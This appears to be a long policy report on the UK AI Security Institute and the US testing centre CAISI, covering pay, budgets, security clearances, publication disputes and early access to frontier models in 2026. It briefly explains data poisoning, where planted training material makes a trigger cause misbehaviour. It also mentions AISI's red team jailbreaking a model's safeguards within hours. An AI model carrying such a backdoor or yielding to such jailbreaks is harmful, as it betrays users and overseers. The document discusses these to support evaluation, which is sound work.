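Besides pay, AISI offers recruits early access to unreleased models, close contact with the Prime Minister's office and work in the public interest, which some staff described to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". Public service can be expensive for those who join. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and its value has risen enormously since.

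Hiring rules, as well as pay, made recruitment difficult. British law requires departments to fill most civil service jobs on merit after a fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission enforces this. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached it in 2024 because it wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who had established expectations of an employer. The Commission granted AISI an exemption of a kind that generally lets a department appoint people without the full competition, often for a fixed term. A candidate with several offers is unlikely to wait months for a government panel to meet, so the exemption may matter as much as the allowance.

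AISI can also borrow people on secondment from a university or company, which usually remains their employer. This avoids both the competition and the pay scale. DSIT runs an Expert Exchange Programme to bring outsiders in and has set up a separate function to find AI specialists. Someone seconded from a developer would have a conflict of interest if they tested the product of the company they will return to. The same concern applies less strongly to permanent staff, including several leaders who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

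The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Not every role needs security vetting. However, *Research Scientist*, the institute's job listing for a chemistry and biology post, required Developed Vetting, a very demanding clearance, and restricted who could apply. Such requirements may exclude the best-qualified biologists from the post where their expertise is most needed.

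Turnover is most visible among AISI's leaders. In December 2025 its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that he had joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont, 2025). By mid-2026 he was interim director and the government was advertising the post. Henry de Zoete was director by early September, and by late November he shared the post with Nate Burnikell. On 23 September the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

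A "tour of duty" implies that researchers will leave. If technical staff stay for two years on average, AISI has to recruit 50 every year to remain at 100, and if they stay for three, it has to recruit about 33. A smaller institute that copied this model would lose the same share of its staff each year and have fewer people to train their replacements.

### What the computing is for

AISI has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, through the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for British researchers, and a national programme to build a still larger machine. This sum is separate from the £66 million, and AISI shares the equipment with many other users. Some of the equipment is not yet in place. Isambard-AI opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, but the government has committed £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource 20-fold.

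As a rough estimate, if £1.5 billion of machines last five years, they cost £300 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. At that rate, 1% of their time would be worth £3 million a year to AISI, and 5% would be worth £15 million.

Such machines can run open-weight models. AISI tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for its July 2026 comparison with closed models. According to AISI, the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models had been wider through most of 2025, at six to ten months. Anyone can rent hardware for this testing, but a state that has its own can keep the tests and results entirely private.

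Training experiments need more computing power. AISI has run a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that a chosen trigger later makes the model misbehave. To measure how much planted material an attack takes, researchers have to train models repeatedly with different amounts of it. They can't use a finished commercial model because they don't control its training data.

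The test networks run on the servers that AISI bought for them. A supercomputer full of AI chips would be a poor substitute.

AISI can't run Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra on any of this equipment, because developers keep the parameters of their closed models. Its requests normally go to computers that the developer owns or rents. A state could own a very large supercomputer and still be unable to test the most capable models. AISI paid for access to developers' models in its March 2026 cyber study. Before release, a model may not have a public price, and the developer may let testers use it for free.

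### Where £66 million might go

The published figures allow a rough division of the annual budget. Everything in the table below is an estimate.

A technical employee on £110,000, the middle of level 5, costs about £142,000 a year. That includes a pension contribution of about £16,200 and £15,750 in employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax of 15% on pay above £5,000. Employing 110 such people would cost £15.6 million a year. Another 70 staff in policy and operations would cost £5.6 million, assuming £80,000 each including pension and National Insurance.

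Grant spending is harder to assign to a single year. AISI has more than £15 million for outside researchers, or about £6 million a year if spent over two and a half years. This includes a £5 million Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project (SC Magazine UK, *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*). Another programme, the Alignment Project, is distributing up to £27 million, according to the AI minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A consortium funds it, so AISI's share is smaller.

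If AISI tested 15 models a year and ran ten sets of tests on each, with each set costing the same $7,800 as the cyber round, the computing would cost $1.17 million a year, or about £0.9 million. If each of the 110 technical staff also used £40,000 of tokens and rented computing a year for research, the total would be about £5 million.

| Item | Central estimate | Plausible range | Share of £66 million |
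|---|---|---|---|
| People | £21 million | £17–29 million | 32% |
| Grants | £6 million | £5–10 million | 9% |
| Tokens and rented computing | £5 million | £3–10 million | 8% |
| Outside contracts and everything else | £34 million | £17–41 million | 52% |

The last row is the remainder, which has to cover laboratory studies, paid participants, secure offices, servers and specialist firms. That is a lot of money for these items, since four uplift trials and six realistic networks would cost at most about £4.4 million at the prices estimated for a single round. AISI probably has more staff or spends more on computing than the central estimates assume, or doesn't spend its whole budget. Its accounts would show how it spends the money.

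Across most of the range, AISI could probably afford to double technical pay but not to match the companies. Doubling the pay of all 110 technical staff would cost about £13.9 million, which the budget could probably absorb if ministers were willing to pay researchers far more than the Prime Minister. Matching the companies at $2 million a year each would cost about £165 million, two and a half times AISI's whole budget.

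### Thirty models and Claude Mythos Preview

By December 2025, AISI had evaluated over 30 models in about two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Some were open-source, so AISI didn't test all of them before release. DSIT's annual report in July 2026 still gave the total as "more than 30", although AISI had tested several more by then.

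Thirty models in two years is 15 a year. Dividing £66 million by 15 gives £4.4 million per model, about 40 to 120 times the cost of one cyber round. The comparison is unfair to AISI, which tests many subjects and also does a great deal of research. But a finance ministry that knows only the cost of a round will badly underestimate the cost of being able to run one whenever a developer asks.

The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why that readiness is useful. Anthropic announced the model but withheld it from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. It gave access to selected organisations, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States among them, according to The New York Times.

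AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, though it may have received the model earlier and spent longer than that on testing. It could publish this quickly because it already had the test network and results for older models. The remaining computing was modest. The ten attempts at The Last Ones used at most a billion tokens in total, which would cost between $200 and $15,000 at the prices in the worked budget.

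techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that the tests showed Mythos Preview was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had tested before. The technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister soon warned businesses, in an open letter dated 15 April, that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare criminal expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre also published a letter in the *Financial Times*, urging organisations to raise their basic standards of security.

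Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said on 28 April that many countries were "extremely interested" in working with AISI, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) also reported a plan to publish best practice on evaluation in July.

It is harder to say what would have happened without AISI. Anthropic had already restricted the model, so the British result didn't cause that decision. Ministers might also have written to businesses because of the company's announcement alone. AISI added a measurement by people with no product to sell, and stated clearly the limits of that measurement. A health ministry could reasonably have given that more weight than a developer's account of its own product.

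### Criticisms and replies

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. They advise it to do only what others can't, and to avoid becoming a research funder. AISI already makes grants, however, and there is a case for them because they pay for work by researchers who would never join the civil service for £145,000. But choosing projects and reading results takes time from the experts who test models. With grants of £200,000 each, the Challenge Fund alone gives them at least 25 projects to select and follow.

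Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for private testing firms and to support government purchasing, which they accept would require a political decision to widen its mandate. They expect AISI to free some capacity by doing less testing before release. That might be enough capacity for the new work, but staff who can test an unreleased model are not always the right people to write a procurement standard, and a team that stops testing new models will gradually lose the skill.

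Ministers have shown more confidence. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs and peers that AISI had "some of the world's most exceptional talent" and that the government had retained and increased its capability. He also said he saw no reason to change AISI's design, though he would keep it under review, according to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). But he declined to call himself "deeply confident" that Britain could meet the challenges of frontier AI.

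A second complaint is that outsiders can't easily tell what AISI is for. *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), from the technology secretary to the chair of a Commons committee, explained that the institute's new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI's current research also covers persuasion, alignment and society's resilience to AI, which fit the word "security" less neatly. Another reason for the name, according to Narayan, was that it probably affected AISI's ability to attract certain kinds of people.

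Parliament has asked the government more than once to clarify AISI's role. In July 2025 a minister was asked how AISI differed from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, replied that AISI's job was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways to reduce them. Three months later a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government by describing its commitment to research on the most serious emerging risks. By October 2026 Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, was asking whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

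The uncertainty affects staffing. Developers are likely to speak more freely to researchers than to inspectors. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI has early access because developers respect it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) attributes AISI's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and calls for the government to protect and strengthen both. An inspector's role might strain that cooperation, and would require AISI to recruit lawyers and case officers as well as engineers.

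Critics also object to AISI's secrecy. According to The New York Times, it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and it receives no information about how developers train the leading models. Even where the secrecy is justified, taxpayers can check only part of what £66 million buys, so Parliament's access to AISI matters more.

In 2026 that access was poor. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet AISI as part of an inquiry. AISI took nearly two months to offer a date, which fell in the party conference recess, when MPs were unavailable. Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to demand a better date and gave him eight days to reply (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI had a new director and was moving between departments at the time, which may explain some of the delay, but it is still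 a poor result for an institute that can publish its findings on a new AI model within a week.

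## The United States: a small centre, classified testing and security clearances

Most frontier developers are American, but the US government gives its testing centre far less money than Britain gives AISI. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, runs on $10 million to $15 million a year, against AISI's £66 million, or about $88 million. It manages on this budget largely because intelligence agencies and energy laboratories lend it experts, private organisations share their tests, and developers hand over models to a government that could harm their business. This saves money, but people outside CAISI control much of what it needs. In 2026 they also decided who would run it and what it could publish.

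### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that reflects President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Leong (2026) reported the change of vocabulary on 30 September in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Most documents about the centre's funding and work use CAISI.

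Its leaders have changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

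### Which budget figure to use

Published figures for CAISI's budget conflict mainly because they measure different things. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside $55 million for AI work across NIST and allowed CAISI up to $10 million of it. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from a federal technology fund.

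These figures are budgets, and CAISI's actual spending may differ. The loan period has ended, so $10 million is probably the better guide to what CAISI has now. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still gave that figure in November and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which is consistent with these figures if CAISI's total includes the loan.

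Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI would require "closer to $100 million a year". IFP reached a similar figure by listing the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI and estimating the staff needed for each. A "limited" centre, costing $26 million a year, could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million a year, including $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field.

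Each technical post in the estimate costs about $350,000 a year, from a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and a share of NIST's running costs. The salary is close to the £145,000 that AISI pays at its top level. IFP then adds 10% for overheads, and on top of that subtotal 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. The number of people a budget can support is therefore roughly

posts = budget ÷ ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18)

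The posts in this table come from that formula and are estimates.

| Annual amount | What it is | Posts it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Amount in the House bill, H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
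| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of need | 220 |

Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If AISI employs about 180 people, CAISI probably has fewer than 60, and the formula's estimate is about 30. With 30 staff, one team of five would be a sixth of the organisation.

The $84 million could prove too low. IFP expects tests to last for many years once built, freeing their builders for other work. But in 2026, new models finished AISI's cyber ranges within months, so CAISI would probably have to keep paying most of its test builders. The computing share, about $5.7 million, may also be too low if long runs become normal.

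The think tank's comparison with Britain is less convincing. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it matched Britain's share of government spending. But Britain's £66 million is about 0.005% of its roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of a $7 trillion federal budget is about $350 million.

### The bills to put CAISI in law

No statute specifically establishes CAISI, so Lutnick could change its name and mission by announcement. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop. Transformer attributes the lower figure to House rules, which prevented the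 bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, then $20 million.

The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with testing for danger. A more ambitious draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. A related bill on AI standards, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

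Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A bill that passes would only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. Legal permanence might still help recruitment, because candidates might hesitate to join an organisation that has changed its name twice and may change departments. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the July hearing that people with the right skills could easily earn more in industry and that he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty".

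### Borrowed experts, tests and models

CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the other members as the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, so it knows how real intruders work. The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons and own some of the world's largest supercomputers. A small civilian centre could not hire this expertise itself.

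The borrowed staff's salaries come out of other budgets, some of them classified, so the United States spends more on testing than CAISI's $10 million. A country without nuclear laboratories or a large intelligence service couldn't get the same results for the same money.

But the lending agencies have their own priorities, and the partnership doesn't guarantee every member access to a model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's hospitals and power stations, belongs to TRAINS through its parent department. According to IFP, CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release.

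CAISI gets access to private tests and data through research agreements with organisations outside government, such as METR, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first test from the company's work with CAISI.

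Developers provide the models under voluntary memoranda of understanding. These give CAISI privileged access before and after release, a confidential channel for results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that its staff may try to break a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. The new agreements also cover testing in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Commerce Department later removed a description of these agreements from its website without explanation.

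By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. From October 2023 to early May 2026 it had about $34 million, including its share of the loan, or less than $850,000 per evaluation. AISI's corresponding figure is £4.4 million per model. The two figures may not be comparable, because a CAISI "evaluation" may be a quick automated test, and CAISI's count includes Chinese models that anyone can download.

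The US government can also give American developers reasons to cooperate that British officials can't. During 2026 the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. A company that has seen this is unlikely to refuse a request for early access. This influence also affects allies. Britain lost early access to new models in September 2026 after a request to withhold them.

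CAISI has little say in how officials use that power. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but Transformer concludes that senior officials and business leaders competing for the President's attention determined the outcome. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety documents for those models listed several weaknesses found by Britain's AISI and none from CAISI, which may reflect CAISI's confidentiality as much as its skill.

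### How security clearances work

Evaluators need a security clearance before they can use classified information from the NSA or the weapons laboratories. The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do. Material that would reveal intelligence sources or methods usually carries an additional restriction, Sensitive Compartmented Information. Information about nuclear weapons design falls under a separate system, in which the Energy Department grants a "Q" clearance for the most sensitive material.

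People can apply for a clearance only if an agency or contractor sponsors them for a job that requires one. They then complete a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against records. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and people who know them. Officials weigh the findings against 13 published guidelines, which include foreign influence and financial trouble. The NSA also requires a polygraph test. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. Clearance holders may see only the secrets that their work requires.

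In 2025 the fastest 90% of Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average, and Secret clearances took roughly half as long. An agency can sometimes grant interim access within weeks if early checks find no problems. Otherwise, a government that starts vetting a biologist when a developer offers a new model for testing will finish long after the model is released.

The investigation costs the sponsoring agency several thousand dollars, but the delay can cost much more. At $350,000 a year per post, eight months of an employee's time costs about $233,000. CAISI can avoid most of this loss by giving new staff unclassified work while they wait. An agency with only classified work would have to pay new staff to do very little or risk losing them to another employer.

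Cleared staff who handle the most sensitive intelligence also need a specially built room with controlled entry, protection against eavesdropping and a ban on personal phones. Even a small one commonly costs several hundred thousand dollars. Its computers connect only to classified networks, so an engineer can't simply download a new software library or copy a transcript to a laptop.

AI testing adds an unusual difficulty, because evaluators can't send a classified question to a developer's ordinary servers without disclosing it. Either the developer has to install its model on an approved classified network, or the evaluators have to write an unclassified substitute. Installing the model puts the developer's most valuable property on someone else's machines and uses up days of a short testing window. Open-weight models avoid the problem, since an agency can copy one onto its own classified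 computers.

### Nationality and the British comparison

Only US citizens can hold a full American security clearance. In exceptional cases, an agency may give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to information classified no higher than Secret. Naturalised citizens are eligible for clearance, though a researcher whose parents live in China can expect a longer investigation and may not pass. Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, so the rule excludes people whom developers can freely hire.

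Suppose that 100 qualified researchers would accept a classified post. If half are citizens, and a fifth of those take another job during the eight months of vetting, 40 remain. A higher salary may reduce the losses during vetting, but it can't make the 50 non-citizens eligible.

Citizenship rules also restrict CAISI's hiring for unclassified work, because most permanent federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens and nationals. Most of AISI's technical posts have no such rule.

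Britain relies more on length of residence. A Security Check, the ordinary clearance for Secret material, normally requires about five years in the country. Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material, normally requires about ten years and includes a detailed interview about the candidate's private life and finances. Departments can make exceptions, and some reserve their most sensitive posts for British nationals.

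| Clearance | Regular access to | Usual eligibility | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Secret | Citizens | 4–5 months |
| US Top Secret | Top Secret | Citizens | 8 months |
| UK Security Check | Secret | 5 years' residence | 5 weeks |
| UK Developed Vetting | Top Secret | 10 years' residence | 4–5 months |

The American times are averages from 2025, while the British ones are official targets from recent years. The vetting service has sometimes missed those targets badly, so the real gap may be smaller. A foreign researcher who has just arrived in London can't get Developed Vetting quickly either, but AISI can employ that researcher on unclassified tests and apply for clearance later, which CAISI usually can't do.

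A security clearance from one country doesn't give access to another's secrets. The United States marks some material as closed to all foreigners, including cleared officials from its closest allies. A country that wants to test with classified knowledge therefore needs its own intelligence or an agreement to share another country's.

### Which tests need cleared staff

People without clearances can do much of a frontier evaluation. Capture-the-flag challenges, cyber ranges built from publicly known weaknesses, software and mathematics tasks, and checks for cheating all use unclassified material. Most tests of safeguards do too, because an evaluator doesn't need to know the secret details of a weapons programme to establish that a model answers dangerous questions. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI publicly describes its role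 as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks.

A test needs cleared staff when the question or the correct answer is secret. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because only someone who knows how the weapons work can judge whether a model's design advice is useful. Some chemical and biological tests also need cleared staff, because evaluators have to know what state weapons programmes tried and where they failed. An uncleared chemist can judge whether a synthesis is plausible, but may not know which step stopped a real programme.

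In cybersecurity, the secrets are usually software vulnerabilities that the manufacturer doesn't know about, and intelligence about particular attackers. The NSA might know, for example, that a criminal group breaks into hospital networks through a certain brand of scanner but then can't get any further. Testers could build a copy of such a network and see whether a model can. A test on an ordinary cyber range would show only that the model is good at attacking networks in general.

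An unclassified test can also produce results that need to be kept secret. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used hospital software, publishing the transcript would show attackers how to exploit it. An institute that does no classified testing therefore still needs secure storage and someone who knows whom to warn.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moved part of frontier testing into this classified system. It required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, within 60 days (by 1 August), to create a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber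 Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

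The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even 30 days is rarely enough for an uplift study, and a developer may offer fewer or none. Preparing a classified environment would take some of that time unless the developer had arranged it in advance.

CAISI had a smaller role in this process than its earlier work might suggest. The final order added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials the three lead agencies must consult, but it doesn't name CAISI. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

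There is a good case for putting the NSA in charge, because it has the relevant secrets, secure networks and far more cleared cyber specialists than CAISI could recruit. However, the classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so biological and chemical testing still depends on CAISI and its partners. The order provides no money, so agencies have to carry it out with what Congress has already given them.

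### The dispute over publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. The newspaper linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results within government.

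Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public comparisons had shown American businesses the weaknesses of Chinese models. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, and it may let the director decide only which models are covered.

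CAISI has published assessments since then. On 8 July, it finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released 22 days earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its general abilities matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber abilities matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

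In its 17 July summary, CAISI (2026) plots models on a scale where 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. CAISI also reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits and block fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison.

NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and a July test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, done with AISI. More recently, CAISI has issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to uplift studies that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ABC News therefore overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

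The list includes no assessment since June devoted to an American model. Such reports were already rare, and the last ones listed are joint tests with AISI from around the end of 2024. The instruction may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, but it had not been publishing them regularly. The reports on Chinese models still include some American results for comparison.

Reports on Chinese models have become narrower too. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether these models repeat Communist Party positions and to publish the results "as appropriate". In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the latest assessments no longer included these tests. Publishing propaganda tests wouldn't help a hacker, so the risk of misuse can't easily explain their absence.

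Secrecy is easier to justify for test questions, unknown vulnerabilities and the methods that made an attack work. Developers may also share more if they know embarrassing results will stay private. Even withholding a bare score has some justification, since criminals can use it to choose which model to steal or break into.

Yet CAISI has announced that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, will help users develop exploits, while saying much less about American models whose makers can control access and repair safeguards. If CAISI wanted only to keep criminals from learning which tools to use, one would expect it to say less about GLM-5.2 than about the American models. Its disclosures fit better with protecting confidential agreements and publicising the faults of Chinese competitors, though officials also have reason to be cautious because the newest American models are more capable.

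Without CAISI's results as a public baseline, those who used them, including companies choosing a model, researchers checking their own tests and foreign governments, have to rely more on developers' accounts of their own products. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should have verifiable evidence and not have to accept AI's results entirely on trust in institutions. AISI's report on Mythos Preview suggests a workable compromise, because it gave scores, token budgets and limitations without publishing the attack tasks.

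The people who restricted publication have since gained more control over the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think it could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Because few results on American models are published, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that had happened.

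The June order directs CISA to help rural hospitals obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Results from the classified tests that determine which models are covered could also help a hospital decide which attacks to prepare for, but its network manager almost certainly has no clearance to read them.

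## Britain's loss of early model access in September 2026

In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. According to press reports, the US government dropped the request 17 days later. AISI's budget was the same as in June, when Anthropic had let it test two new models before release. The episode suggests that, however well a government funds its institute, early access to models still depends on others' permission.

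### From the June export ban to the October reversal

The US government had already cut off foreign users once that year. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*.

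Accounts of what prompted the order differ. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote on launch day that his team had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) within hours of getting Fable 5, and had extended it to some multi-step attacks after two more days. According to Wheatley, the Wall Street Journal instead traced the order to Amazon, whose chief executive had warned the Treasury Secretary about results from Amazon's researchers. Anthropic said officials had misunderstood a narrow problem. If AISI's finding contributed to the order, its testing helped cause British users to lose access to the model.

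More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that it took good tools away from defenders (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). By the end of June the administration also faced criticism for limits on OpenAI (Combs, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the Anthropic restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

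US officials kept control of who could use the strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI share their best cyber models with selected organisations through the Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that by mid-July the companies needed government approval for their lists of members. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme for early access, with rules that were unclear to outsiders.

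On 1 September Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for approved users. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, the first time it had not been given an Anthropic model before release. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

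The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, another leading model, which AISI did not get early access to. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that the US government would soon be the only one reviewing frontier models.

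On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later Politico reported the American request. It came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had also told CAISI to pause its public reports. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

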